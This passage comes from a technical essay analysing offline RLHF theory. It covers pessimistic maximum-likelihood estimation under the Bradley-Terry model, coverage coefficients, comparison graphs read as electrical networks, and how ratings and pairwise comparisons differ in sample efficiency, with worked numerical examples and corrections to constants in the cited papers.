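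Action 2 has features (1, 0, 0), and its penalty is $f\sqrt n$. The $\sqrt n$ cancels the one in $f$, so the penalty does not change as the dataset grows. It should not change, because the dataset contains only one comparison about bleach at every sample size.

With $C=1$, $\delta=0.05$, $d=3$ and the value of $\gamma$ from the paper's main text, $f$ is about $46.5/\sqrt n$. If the rater preferred bleach in the single comparison, the scores are as follows:

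| Action | Estimated reward | Penalty at 10,000 comparisons | Penalty at 1,000,000 | Score at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bleach, steps) | 1.46 | 46.5 | 46.5 | −45.0 |
| 2 (bleach) | 1.36 | 46.5 | 46.5 | −45.1 |
| 3 (water) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (water, steps) | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At 10,000 comparisons action 4 has a score of −0.36, and the rule chooses action 3, which loses 0.1. Action 4 overtakes action 3 when $f$ falls below 0.1, at around 220,000 comparisons. By comparison, about 1,100 comparisons are enough to get the sign of $\theta_2$ right 95% of the time.

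The required number is proportional to $C^2$, so with $C=0.1$ it would be about 2,200. But if $C$ is below roughly 0.03, the penalty on bleach no longer outweighs its inflated estimate.

### What the simulations add

Zhu and colleagues ran both methods on this example with between 10 and 500 comparisons, 100 times for each sample size. They report that the greedy policy stays bad even though the MLE converges in the weighted norm, and that the suboptimality of pessimistic MLE vanishes. They do not report the constant in the penalty.

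$C$ must have been small. With $C=1$, $f$ is still 2.1 at 500 comparisons, and the limit on the weights keeps every possible estimate of $\theta_2$ below 1.64. The rule would then choose plain cold water in every run, and its loss would stay at exactly 0.1. The simulations therefore support the method with a tuned, or at least well-chosen, penalty, but not with one computed from conservative constants. They also aren't independent evidence that greedy MLE fails in practice, because they use the same data as the proof.

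In a second set of simulations, Zhu and colleagues drew features and weights at random from a three-dimensional normal distribution and compared two ways of fitting the weights to rankings of four or nine answers. One splits each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, and treats the pairs as if they were separate judgements. The other uses the probability of the whole ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Both estimates improved with more data, but the whole-ranking estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for nine answers than for four. This agrees with the standard theory, since the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers overlap and contain less information than 36 separate comparisons.

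### The guarantee, and the baseline behind it

Theorem 3.2 is the general guarantee for pessimistic MLE. Apart from the small term with $\lambda$, it limits the suboptimality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\cdot\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\phi(s,\pi^\star(s))-v\big]\Big\|_2 .$$

The first factor is the size of the ellipsoid. The second, the linear counterpart of the coverage coefficient, measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy.

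As in the proof for LCB, if the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the loss is at most the best policy's value minus its score. This difference is at most $2f$ times the coverage factor, because the true weights and the worst plausible weights both lie within $f$ of the estimate. The constant $C$ absorbs the 2. The same argument bounds the loss relative to any other policy, so pessimistic MLE competes with every policy that the data cover well.

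The learner subtracts the reference vector $v$ from every action's features before computing the scores. Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so a lower bound on an action's absolute reward is meaningless. The learner can instead bound how much better an action is than a baseline with features $v$. Zhu and colleagues motivate $v$ with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second feature, so the coverage factor grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks if $v=0$, but is at most 1 if $v=(1,0)$.

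Subtracting a constant vector $v$ can change the pessimistic policy, because the penalty depends on $v$. Their remark that the policy stays the same is true only of the greedy rule, whose choice depends only on differences between estimated rewards. In the four-action example, $v=0$ happens to be the feature vector of action 3, so the scores above are lower bounds on how much better each answer is than plain cold water.

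The choice of $v$ matters a lot here. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data. In their example that is action 2, which appears in every comparison. With this baseline, action 2 has a score of 0, action 1 has a small penalty, and both water answers have the enormous penalty. Pessimistic MLE then picks bleach every time, whatever the result of the single comparison, and loses at least 1. The theorem remains correct, but its bound is useless because the data do not cover the difference between action 4 and action 2.

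It is easier to see what is going on with a second world in which raters and users are happy with bleach. Let $\theta_1=+1$ and leave $\theta_2$ at 0.1. The four rewards are now 1.1, 1, 0 and 0.1, and bleach in numbered steps is the best answer. For large $n$, the expected losses are:

| Rule | Bleach is bad ($\theta_1=-1$) | Bleach is good ($\theta_1=+1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy MLE | 0.27 | 0.27 |
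| Pessimistic MLE, action 3 as baseline | 0 | 1.0 |
| Pessimistic MLE, action 2 as baseline | 1.0 | 0 |

The single comparison is the only evidence that distinguishes the two worlds. Any rule that uses it misjudges bleach with probability at least 27% in one of them, and a misjudgement costs at least 1, so no rule can have a smaller worst-case loss than the greedy rule's 0.27. Pessimistic MLE avoids the loss in the first world because its baseline settles the question in advance. (Neither the table nor this argument is in the paper.)

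So whether the greedy rule's failure is the algorithm's fault depends on what the learner may assume. If developers have good reason to think that the best answer differs from plain cold water only in ways that raters have judged often, they should use pessimism with water as the baseline, because the greedy rule makes no use of that knowledge. Without such a reason, the data are not enough to choose between bleach and water. LCB on a table of ratings avoids this difficulty because ratings have a fixed zero point, so the penalty needs no baseline.

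### The cost of a wide range of rewards

The factor $\gamma$ in the ellipsoid measures how informative the least informative comparison could be. When two rewards differ by $\Delta$, the variance of the result is

$$\frac{1}{2+e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

This equals 1/4 for equal rewards and falls exponentially as the difference grows, because a nearly certain result carries little information about the exact size of the difference. A learner needs about 400 comparisons to estimate a difference near zero with a standard error of 0.1, and about 2,200 for a difference near 3. A few comparisons are enough to show that blotting is better than bleach, but in a linear model the size of the difference also matters, because the learner uses it to estimate the rewards of other answers.

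Zhu and colleagues insert the largest difference that their assumptions allow. If feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$, a reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$, and two rewards can differ by $2LB$. The proof accordingly has $\gamma=1/(2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB})$. The main text prints $LB$ in place of $2LB$, which in general is too small. In the four-action example $L=\sqrt2$ and $B=2$, and the choice of $\gamma$ changes the amount of data needed more than anything else does:

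| Difference inserted into $\gamma$ | $1/\gamma$ | Comparisons before action 4 beats action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.66 (proof) | 288 | 50 million |
| 2.83 (main text) | 19 | 220,000 |
| 1.63 (largest possible for the pairs that raters saw) | 7.3 | 32,000 |
| 0.1 (true difference between actions 1 and 2) | 4.0 | 9,600 |

The main-text value happens to be valid in this example because the features of the compared answers differ by a vector of length 1. The learner could even use the third row, since it knows which pairs the raters saw. Only the fourth row requires knowing the true rewards.

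For the chatbot with rewards between 0 and 4, $1/\gamma$ would be about 57. The penalty would be 14 times as large as it would be for answers of nearly equal quality, and the learner would need 200 times as many comparisons to shrink it to the same size.

### A lower bound of the same form

Theorem 3.10 shows that the dependence on coverage and on the number of features is unavoidable. It applies to the class of problems whose coverage factor, with $v=0$, is at most $\Lambda$. For $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and large enough $n$, there are features for which every method has a suboptimality of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem in this class.

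The construction has $d/3$ prompts with three answers each. The third answer to each prompt is a baseline with zero features. Most comparisons are between the second answer and the baseline, and only a share $2/\Lambda^2$ are between the first answer and the baseline. The first answer is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, by the same gap, and which one it is varies separately by prompt. The learner has about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ comparisons per prompt to decide whether the first answer is better or worse. If the gap is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, these are too few for any algorithm to avoid being wrong on a constant fraction of the prompts.

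The theorem requires only that $n$ be at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, but the proof as written needs more data. It assumes a gap below $1/(6d)$, which holds only when $n$ exceeds $12d^3\Lambda^2$. For a model with a thousand features and $\Lambda=2$, that means more than 48 billion comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that pessimistic MLE is optimal up to a constant factor. This holds only if one treats the range of the rewards as fixed, because the factor $\gamma$ appears in the upper bound but not in the lower one. With $1/\gamma=288$, the two bounds are far apart, and the theorems do not establish how much of the difference another method could remove.

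### An ellipsoid or a box

The set of plausible weights can have shapes other than an ellipsoid. In *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) study a family of shapes for learning from ratings. The family includes the ellipsoid and, at one end, a box that limits the error in each direction separately after rescaling by the amount of data. For a table of ratings, the box gives exactly the LCB rule.

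If $u=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s,\pi^\star(s))]$ describes the coverage of the best policy, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of the rated features, the two guarantees are

$$\sqrt{\frac{8d\log(d/\delta)}{n}}\;\|u\|_2\ \text{ (ellipsoid)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{8\log(d/\delta)}{n}}\;\|u\|_1\ \text{ (box)}.$$

The sum of the absolute entries of a vector, $\|u\|_1$, is never more than $\sqrt d$ times its length $\|u\|_2$, so the box's guarantee is never worse than the ellipsoid's. With 100 features, of which only one matters for the best policy, the box's guarantee is ten times better, so it needs a hundredth of the data to match the ellipsoid's. The ellipsoid allows for errors in all directions together, even those the best policy does not use. If the best policy depends on all 100 directions equally, the two guarantees are the same. Li, Ma and Srebro also prove that the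 ellipsoid does worse on some problems, so its disadvantage is not just a weakness of the analysis.

The box has its own drawback, since its guarantee depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the feature vectors and the weights together leaves every reward unchanged, but it can change the box's guarantee by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. Only the ellipsoid is unaffected by rotation. Li, Ma and Srebro tested the effect on a bandit with 100 features and a single state, averaging over 100 trials. They took the results as evidence that the ellipsoid fails to exploit easy problems, here meaning those whose true weight vector lies along one of the axes. A table has natural axes, one per action, but the right axes for features taken from a neural network are much less clear.

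A box-shaped confidence set would lead to the same choices in the four-action example, because the directions of the data already coincide with the axes and the penalties on actions 2 and 4 are again proportional to $\sqrt n$ and $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$. Changing the shape of the set also does not remove the need for a baseline.

The theory is less useful when the reward model is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable in that case, and they regard the penalties that keep a language model close to its original policy as a substitute. They also bound the estimation error for nonlinear rewards, but the bound contains a term that does not shrink as the amount of data grows.

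### Longer interactions

Zhu and colleagues extend their results beyond the one-step model in two ways.

In the first, raters compare two whole conversations that start from the same prompt, and the BTL model applies to the total reward of each. The covariance matrix is now built from differences between the conversations' summed features. Suppose that in every compared pair, the conversation with the polite opening also has the correct final answer. The learner can then estimate the combined value of politeness and correctness, but not the value of either alone. This is enough if the best policy has both, but the learner can't judge a policy that is correct but rude.

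The guarantee keeps its form, but the best policy's features are averaged over all the situations the policy leads to. The learner has to know the transition probabilities to compute these averages for every candidate policy, which for a chatbot means knowing how users respond to each possible answer. The factor $\gamma$ also shrinks, because total rewards can differ by $H$ times as much over $H$ steps. With $LB=1$, $1/\gamma$ rises from about 9.5 for one step to about 485 million for ten, and the amount of data the bound requires grows with the square of this number. The calculation uses the largest difference in total reward that the assumptions permit between two conversations, so it is a poor guide to typical ones.

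In the second extension, raters compare two individual answers by how well the conversation would go if every later answer were the best one. The greedy rule works when the comparisons cover all directions well, but Zhu and colleagues offer no pessimistic method for when they don't. A pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on the value of each policy it considers, including policies that give poor later answers, and these comparisons provide information only about the best continuation.

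Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, learn instead from a record of one person acting over many steps. They assume that the person chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their long-run value. Their method estimates those values by maximum likelihood, recovers the rewards by regression, and then plans pessimistically, all without needing to know the transition probabilities. They state that coverage of the best policy is enough, and that the loss depends on coverage and dimension in almost the same way as when the learner observes rewards directly. The bound on the squared error of the estimated values still has a factor of $e^{2H}$, for much the same reason that $\gamma$ is small in the work of Zhu and colleagues.

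Li, Yang and Wang object that the method of Zhu and colleagues implicitly assumes sufficient coverage. The objection is fair for comparisons of single answers in a conversation. But Theorem 3.2 requires only coverage of the best policy relative to the baseline.

Their own method also needs a baseline in every state. It assumes that one known action always has a long-run value of zero, because adding a constant to the values of all the actions in a state changes none of the choices there. Such a constant is harmless in a one-step problem, but it can matter over several steps. For example, a completely short-sighted person's choices show which action she prefers in each situation, but not which situation she would prefer to be in. A planner needs to know that to decide where to steer the conversation, and this method derives it from the assumption about the zero-value action.

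## Comparisons in a table of states and actions, and what coverage then requires

In a table the answers share no features, so the learner can judge an answer only from comparisons that link it to others. Theorem 4 of Ji and colleagues adapts the linear guarantee for pessimistic MLE to this case, and they contrast it with their negative results for ratings. The theorem's coverage assumption, as printed, is much stronger than their description of it. They call it mild and say it essentially requires the data to cover the actions that the best policy takes.

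In their setting, the true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and raters make $n$ comparisons under the BTL model. Each comparison shows two actions $a$ and $a'$ in the same state $s$, with probability $d(s,a,a')$. The learner considers only reward tables whose entries sum to zero and lie between $-R$ and $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem limits the suboptimality to

$$c_0\,C^\dagger R\left(\sqrt{\frac{SA+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{S^2A^2\log(n/\delta)}{n}}\right),\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{R\sqrt{SA}}+e^{-R\sqrt{SA}}},$$

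where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $c_0$ is an unspecified constant. The pairwise coverage coefficient $C^\dagger$ is

$$C^\dagger=\sqrt{\sup_{v}\ \frac{\big(\sum_s\rho(s)\,v(s,\pi^\star(s))\big)^2}{\sum_{s,a,a'}d(s,a,a')\,\big(v(s,a)-v(s,a')\big)^2}}.$$

Here $v$ ranges over all tables whose entries lie between −1 and 1 and sum to zero. We can think of $v$ as a possible error in the estimated rewards. The numerator measures how much the error distorts the value of the best policy, and the denominator measures how much it changes the reward differences that raters judge. The coefficient is large if some error greatly distorts that value but barely changes those differences.

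### The comparisons as an electrical network

Draw a point for every answer and a line between any two answers that raters compare. The denominator then depends only on the lines, and the coefficient has an exact meaning in terms of electric current. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat each line as a wire that conducts better the more often raters compare its two ends. Suppose a wire's resistance is 1 divided by the pair's share of the dataset. Send one unit of current into the network at the best action and take it out in equal parts at every action in the table. The power that the network uses up is $(C^\dagger)^2$. (This reading of the coefficient and the calculations for the examples below are not in the paper by Ji and colleagues.)

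Take the carpet question with three answers, of which blotting is best. Half of the comparisons are between blotting and salt, and half are between salt and bleach. The graph is a chain of two wires, each with resistance 2. One unit of current enters at blotting and a third leaves at each answer, so 2/3 flows through the first wire and 1/3 through the second. The power is

$$2\cdot\Big(\frac23\Big)^2+2\cdot\Big(\frac13\Big)^2=\frac{10}{9},$$

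and $C^\dagger=\sqrt{10/9}$, about 1.05.

Algebra gives the same result. If $x$ is the error in the difference between blotting and salt, and $y$ is the error in the difference between salt and bleach, then blotting's error is $(2x+y)/3$, because the three actions' errors sum to zero. The ratio under the root is then $\frac{(2x+y)^2/9}{(x^2+y^2)/2}$, which has a maximum of 10/9 at $x=2y$. Raters never compare blotting with bleach directly, but they compare each of them with salt, which links the two.

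The error in estimating the difference between two answers depends on their effective resistance, which is the voltage between them when one unit of current enters at one answer and leaves at the other. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that once every connected pair has enough comparisons, the relative error of the best possible estimate scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues bound the error for every pair separately when the rewards have a limited range, with one term for the effective resistance between the two answers and another for how well connected the whole graph is.

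The choice of pairs therefore matters as well as their number. Suppose there are ten answers of nearly equal quality, and raters make 1,000 comparisons, spread evenly over the lines of the graph:

| Which pairs raters compare | Answers at the two ends | Effective resistance | Standard error of their estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in a chain | First and last | 81 | 0.57 |
| Every answer with one common answer | Any two of the others | 18 | 0.27 |
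| All 45 pairs | Any two | 9 | 0.19 |

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the resistance, so the chain needs nine times as many as the full design. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses the graph Laplacian, the same matrix that describes the network, to identify good designs. For large sets of answers, comparing a small random share of the pairs can be enough. With 1,000 answers there are about 500,000 pairs, and a random graph is likely to be connected once it contains somewhat more than 0.7% of them, or about 3,500. Han and colleagues prove that the largest error over all pairs tends to zero if every pair's chance of being chosen exceeds this threshold by a further logarithmic factor, even if some pairs are far more likely to be chosen than others.

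### When nobody compares the third answer

Now suppose that raters compare only blotting and salt. An error of +1/2 for both and −1 for bleach sums to zero and doesn't change the difference between blotting and salt. The denominator is zero and the numerator is 1/4, so $C^\dagger$ is infinite. In the network, a third of the current has to leave at bleach, but no wire connects bleach to the other two actions.

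Blotting nevertheless appears in every comparison. If the same raters had given ratings instead, half of them for blotting and half for salt, the coverage coefficient would be 2 and the absence of bleach from the data would not matter. That absence raises the pairwise coefficient because the reward tables must sum to zero. Under that convention, an answer's reward is its advantage over the average of all the answers, and estimating that average requires some information about bleach.

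The convention affects the algorithm as well as the bound. Let the true rewards be 1 for blotting, 0.5 for salt and 0 for bleach, with $R=1$ and so many comparisons that the learner knows the difference between blotting and salt exactly. The algorithm looks for the policy with the best guaranteed advantage over a uniformly random answer. Always recommending blotting might be worse than a random answer, because bleach might be excellent. Replacing salt with blotting and still recommending bleach a third of the time has a certain advantage of 1/6. This is the best guarantee available, so pessimistic MLE chooses it and loses 1/3 on average, however many comparisons it has. (Ji and colleagues define policies so that they may randomise. If the learner considers only deterministic policies, it picks blotting here.)

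### Some strengthening is unavoidable

Having the best action appear often enough in the data is sufficient with ratings but not with comparisons, even under the best convention. Suppose there are four answers, and raters compare only blotting against salt, and vinegar against bleach. In one world, the rewards are 3 for blotting, 2 for salt, 1 for vinegar and 0 for bleach. In the other, the two pairs swap these values. Each pair's reward difference is 1 in both worlds, so the comparisons look the same. The best answer appears in half of them, but no method can tell whether it is blotting or vinegar, so any rule loses at least 1 on average in one of the two worlds.

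A learner needs a chain of comparisons linking the best action to a reference action it chose in advance. In the example with three answers, salt could be the reference. The assumption printed in the theorem also requires connections to all the other actions, including those the best policy never takes.

### Two prompts and no comparisons between them

With more than one state, the assumption fails even if raters compare every possible pair, because they only compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose 70% of users ask the carpet question, 30% ask for the capital of Australia, and, for simplicity, both prompts have the same number of answers. An error of +1 for every carpet answer and −1 for every capital answer sums to zero and leaves all of the comparisons unchanged, but it changes the value of the best policy by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so $C^\dagger$ is infinite.

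If both prompts were equally common, the two errors would cancel in the numerator and the coefficient could be finite. In general, when comparisons stay within a state and each state has a single best action, $C^\dagger$ is finite only if

- the comparisons connect all the actions within every state, and
- all states are equally likely.

The second condition does not depend on the quality of the data. Because the theorem's data model only includes comparisons within a state, the theorem gives no guarantee for a chatbot whose users ask some questions more often than others. Zhu and colleagues note that their linear results also allow comparisons across states. Such comparisons would connect the graph, but raters would have to make odd judgments, such as whether a carpet tip is better than an answer about Australia.

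A learner does not need to know how good carpet answers are compared with capital answers, because adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change how the policies rank. With unlimited comparisons of all pairs within each prompt, the algorithm finds the best policy in this example. The assumption still fails because the proof bounds the error in the best policy's value, while the choice of policy depends only on differences in value between policies.

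### A reference action in each state

The repair is to measure each reward against a reference action $a_0(s)$ in the same state. In the coefficient, $v(s,\pi^\star(s))$ then becomes

$$v(s,\pi^\star(s))-v(s,a_0(s)),$$

and the entries of $v$ no longer have to sum to zero. A constant error for a whole state now cancels. The current enters at the best action in each state and leaves at that state's reference action, so the square of the new coefficient is

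$$\sum_s\rho(s)^2\,\mathcal R_s,$$

where $\mathcal R_s$ is the effective resistance between the two actions. The printed coefficient and the repaired one compare as follows:

| Example | Printed coefficient | Reference action | Repaired coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blotting–salt and salt–bleach, half each | 1.05 | Salt | 1.41 |
| Only blotting–salt | Infinite | Salt | 1 |
| Two prompts, one pair each, compared as often as users ask | Infinite | The worse answer in each pair | 1 |

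The repaired coefficient is slightly higher in the first row because salt is harder to compare with blotting than the average answer is. That average includes blotting itself, which needs no comparison.

No new theorem is needed, because the general guarantee of Zhu and colleagues lets the learner subtract any reference vector from the features. In a table, the right vector has the entry $\rho(s)$ at the reference action of each state and zeros elsewhere. A small regularising term handles the parts of the table that the comparisons do not determine, and it loosens the guarantee by a constant factor. Ji and colleagues dropped the reference vector when they translated the result. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, handle the same ambiguity by subtracting, for each prompt, the average reward of a "calibration policy".

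The choice of reference action can still decide which answer the learner picks, as in the bleach example with shared features.

### Where the factor of 22,600 comes from

The theorem's constants can also be large. With 5 states, 5 actions and $R=1$, the exponent in $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{25}=5$, so $1/\gamma^2$ is about 22,600. The number of comparisons that the first term requires for a given accuracy is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$.

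The square root of $SA$ enters through the translation from the linear result. Zhu and colleagues limit rewards by the length of the feature vector times the length of the weight vector. In a table, each feature vector has length 1, but the weight vector lists all $SA$ rewards. If each can be as large as $R$, its length can reach $R\sqrt{SA}$. This would be a sensible limit if a single reward could use up the entire length, but the learner already knows that no entry exceeds $R$. Two entries between $-R$ and $R$ differ by at most $2R$, however large the table is. Putting $2R$ into $\gamma$ instead gives the following:

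| Size of the table, with $R=1$ | $1/\gamma^2$ as printed | $1/\gamma^2$ from reward differences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 actions | 91 | 91 |
| 5 states, 5 actions | 22,600 | 91 |
| 10 states, 10 actions | 485 million | 91 |
| 100 states, 10 actions | $3\times10^{27}$ | 91 |

If the learner also restricts its tables to rewards that span a range of at most $R$, as the true rewards do, 91 falls to 26. For a table with fewer than four entries, $R\sqrt{SA}$ is less than $2R$, so the printed value is slightly too optimistic.

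Even 26 overstates the difficulty. It comes from the $\gamma^2$ in the denominator of the general proof's bound. For large datasets, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate depends on the information in each comparison, which is at least $\gamma$, so the factor in the variance is at most $1/\gamma$. That is 5.1 for reward differences up to 1, and it would be 4 if all rewards were equal.

The second term in the theorem, which contains $S^2A^2$, comes from converting between two definitions of coverage. Ji and colleagues define coverage by the probabilities from which the comparisons are drawn, whereas Zhu and colleagues define it by the comparisons in the dataset. With the corrected $\gamma$, the second term is the larger of the two in the table with 25 entries.

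The factor $R$ in front of the bracket also looks like a slip, since the lemma that Ji and colleagues cite doesn't have it. The factor makes no difference for $R=1$ and weakens the bound for larger $R$, but it makes the bound too small when $R$ is small. Suppose the rewards of two answers differ by $R$, and there are $n=1/R^2$ comparisons. The better answer wins so narrowly that any method picks the wrong one at least about 31% of the time in at least one of the two possible orders, and a wrong pick loses $R$ in reward. The printed bound implies that the loss is at most of order $R^2$ with, say, 90% probability, which is false once $R$ is small enough.

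### What remains exponential in the reward range

Removing $\sqrt{SA}$ leaves an exponential dependence on the range of the rewards, and some of it is inherent in BTL data. Suppose a gibberish answer is worth 0 and two sensible answers are worth 10 and 9, but the learner does not know which is which. Raters compare each sensible answer with the gibberish 1,000 times and never compare the sensible answers with each other. The comparison graph is connected, but gibberish beats the better answer only about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other once in 8,100, so there is an 84% chance that it wins none of the 2,000 comparisons. The two sensible answers then have identical records, and any method can only guess which is better. Identifying the better one 95% of the time would take about 75,000 comparisons of each answer with the gibberish. If raters compared the two sensible answers directly,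 the majority result of eleven comparisons would be enough.

A wire's conductance should therefore depend on both the number of comparisons and how informative they are. Han and colleagues use a network weighted this way to give the variance of the estimated difference. Each comparison adds $p(1-p)$ to the conductance, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. In the gibberish example, the path between the sensible answers has a resistance of about 30, so the estimated difference has a standard error of about 5.5, while the true difference is 1.

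The same network shows that a wide range of rewards need not make estimates imprecise. Let eleven answers be worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. If raters compare only neighbours in this order, the variance of the estimated difference between the first and the last is about $509/n$. If they compare only the first with the last, it is about $22{,}000/n$. The variance grows exponentially with the reward gaps within the compared pairs, so a chain of smaller gaps avoids most of the increase.

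Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to online learning in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. They trace the exponential factor in earlier guarantees to comparisons between answers of very different quality. Earlier researchers had conjectured that the factor might be unavoidable. Their algorithm works in stages and compares new answers with those of the policy from the previous stage. As that policy improves, the answers used for comparison improve too, and the number of comparisons needed grows only polynomially with the reward range.

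Li and Yan prove that the choice of opponent can be decisive. In their example, three answers are worth 0, $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$, and the learner draws every opponent from a fixed policy that nearly always gives the worthless answer. With a probability of at least 1/64, the learner keeps a constant loss for up to $e^{r_{\max}}/2$ rounds, or about 11,000 rounds for $r_{\max}=10$, if the fixed policy gives the good answers rarely enough. (Their loss also counts a penalty for departing from the fixed policy.) They also show that an earlier algorithm, which draws both answers from the current policy, can go wrong in another way. It keeps comparing two poor answers with each other, although what it needs to know is how they compare with a third. Their own method compares answers from consecutive policies. When only the reward counts, its total loss over $T$ rounds is of order

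$$\big(A^{3/2}r_{\max}^{3/2}+A^2r_{\max}\big)\sqrt T,$$

up to logarithms.

Both algorithms choose new pairs as they learn, so their guarantees do not carry over to a fixed dataset. An offline learner with only the gibberish comparisons cannot avoid the exponential factor. It can at most fit its penalty to the pairs raters saw, as in the four-action example.

### The same table with clean ratings

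Ji and colleagues call the $1/\sqrt n$ rate of Theorem 4 fast, but LCB has the same rate when the ratings are unbiased and the noise is normal. Their own Theorem 3 then limits its loss to a constant times

$$\sum_s\rho(s)\sqrt{\frac{V\log(SA/\delta)}{n\,d(s,\pi^\star(s))}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of a rating and $d(s,a)$ is the share of ratings that concern action $a$ in state $s$. Neither the size of the table nor the range of the rewards appears exponentially.

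For a numerical comparison, take 5 equally likely states, 5 actions and $R=1$, with data spread evenly over all actions or over all pairs within a state. The printed coefficient is finite here, at 1.26, because the states are equally likely. With $V=1/4$, $\delta=0.05$ and the unspecified constants set to 1, the bounds fall to 0.1 at these sample sizes:

| Guarantee | Records needed |
|---|---|
| LCB on clean ratings | 3,900 |
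| Pessimistic MLE, as printed | 133 million |
| Pessimistic MLE, with $\gamma$ from reward differences of up to 2 | 3.9 million |
| The same, without the second term | 406,000 |

The two theorems may have different unspecified constants, so the table compares their formulas, not the methods' performance. Part of the remaining gap comes from the shape of the confidence set, which is an ellipsoid for pessimistic MLE and a box for LCB.

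Ratings and comparisons themselves differ much less. In this table, the estimated difference between two answers to the same prompt has variance $12.5/n$ with ratings. With comparisons, the variance is between $80/n$ and $102/n$ for large $n$, depending on how far apart the rewards are, so comparisons need about six to eight times as many records for the same accuracy. If the variance of a rating were 2 instead of 1/4, the two kinds of data would be about equally informative.

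## Ratings and comparisons with the same bias, and what people's judgements show

The results so far have set biased ratings against unbiased comparisons. In their Theorem 5, Ji and colleagues give both the same bias. A person who compares two answers now applies the same bias function $\bar h$ as a person who rates them, so answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\bar h(r(a))-\bar h(r(b)))}}.$$

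If people square the rewards, an answer worth 0.1 beats a worthless one in only 50.25% of comparisons, against 52.5% without the bias.

The theorem concerns one prompt with two answers, whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1. The rating noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma^2$, which for normal noise is the variance, and each answer gets half of the ratings. Let $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{pref}}$ be the total numbers of ratings and of comparisons that a learner needs to find the better answer with probability $1-\delta$. Ji and colleagues claim that

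$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}}<0.25\,\sigma^2,$$

so ratings would need fewer records than comparisons whenever the variance is 4 or less.

### The information in one rating and in one comparison

A direct calculation gives a different constant. Let $g$ be the small difference between the two average ratings.

1. With $n$ ratings, half for each answer, the difference between the averages has variance $4\sigma^2/n$. Measuring information as 1 divided by the variance, one rating contributes $1/(4\sigma^2)$.
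2. With $n$ comparisons, the observed win rate has a variance of about $1/(4n)$. The true win rate is about $1/2+g/4$, so an error in the win rate becomes an error four times as large in the estimate of $g$. That estimate has variance $4/n$, and one comparison contributes $1/4$.
3. The ratio of ratings needed to comparisons needed is therefore $\frac14\div\frac1{4\sigma^2}=\sigma^2$.

The ratio of ratings to comparisons needed for the same accuracy hardly changes as the gap $g$ grows. With normal noise, the chance of a wrong choice falls like $e^{-ng^2/(8\sigma^2)}$ for ratings and like $\cosh(g/2)^{-n}$ for comparisons. These are equal when the ratio is $8\sigma^2\log\cosh(g/2)/g^2$, which is about $\sigma^2$ for a tiny gap and $0.96\,\sigma^2$ for the largest possible gap of 1.

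The theorem's inequality is therefore false for normal noise. With a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 1, the learner needs about 1,080 ratings, or about 1,080 comparisons, to pick the better answer 95% of the time. According to the theorem, fewer than 270 ratings would be enough, but with 270 the learner picks the worse answer 21% of the time.

The appendix of the paper contains three slips that all lower the ratio of ratings to comparisons. Ji and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the ratings, but their stated condition requires only a quarter of the ratings that their version of the inequality requires. They then count the ratings of one answer as the total, which halves the number. For the comparisons, they use a form of the Chernoff bound that requires twice as many as necessary when the gap is small. Together these slips make the ratio 16 times too small, and the formula at the end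 of their proof does tend to $\sigma^2/16$ as the gap closes. Ji and colleagues write that it tends to $0.25\,\sigma^2$, which is the result of leaving out a factor of $p/2$, where $p$ is the better answer's win rate.

Correcting the constant lowers the break-even variance from 4 to 1. This matters little for ratings that stay between 0 and 1. Their variance is at most 1/4, so in this model they still need at most a quarter as many records as comparisons. When $A$ answers are compared in all pairs, the break-even variance is $2(A-1)/A$, which is 1.6 for the five answers per prompt in the earlier example.

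The ratio does not depend on the bias function, so squaring raises both requirements by about the same factor. Squared comparisons therefore have the same slow $n^{-1/4}$ rate as squared ratings.

### A noise level fixed in advance

Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have no provable advantage over ratings when both are equally biased and uncertain. They argue from the practical success of systems trained on comparisons that people's comparisons probably contain less bias and noise than their ratings. On this view, the better guarantees for comparisons come from the assumptions of the BTL model.

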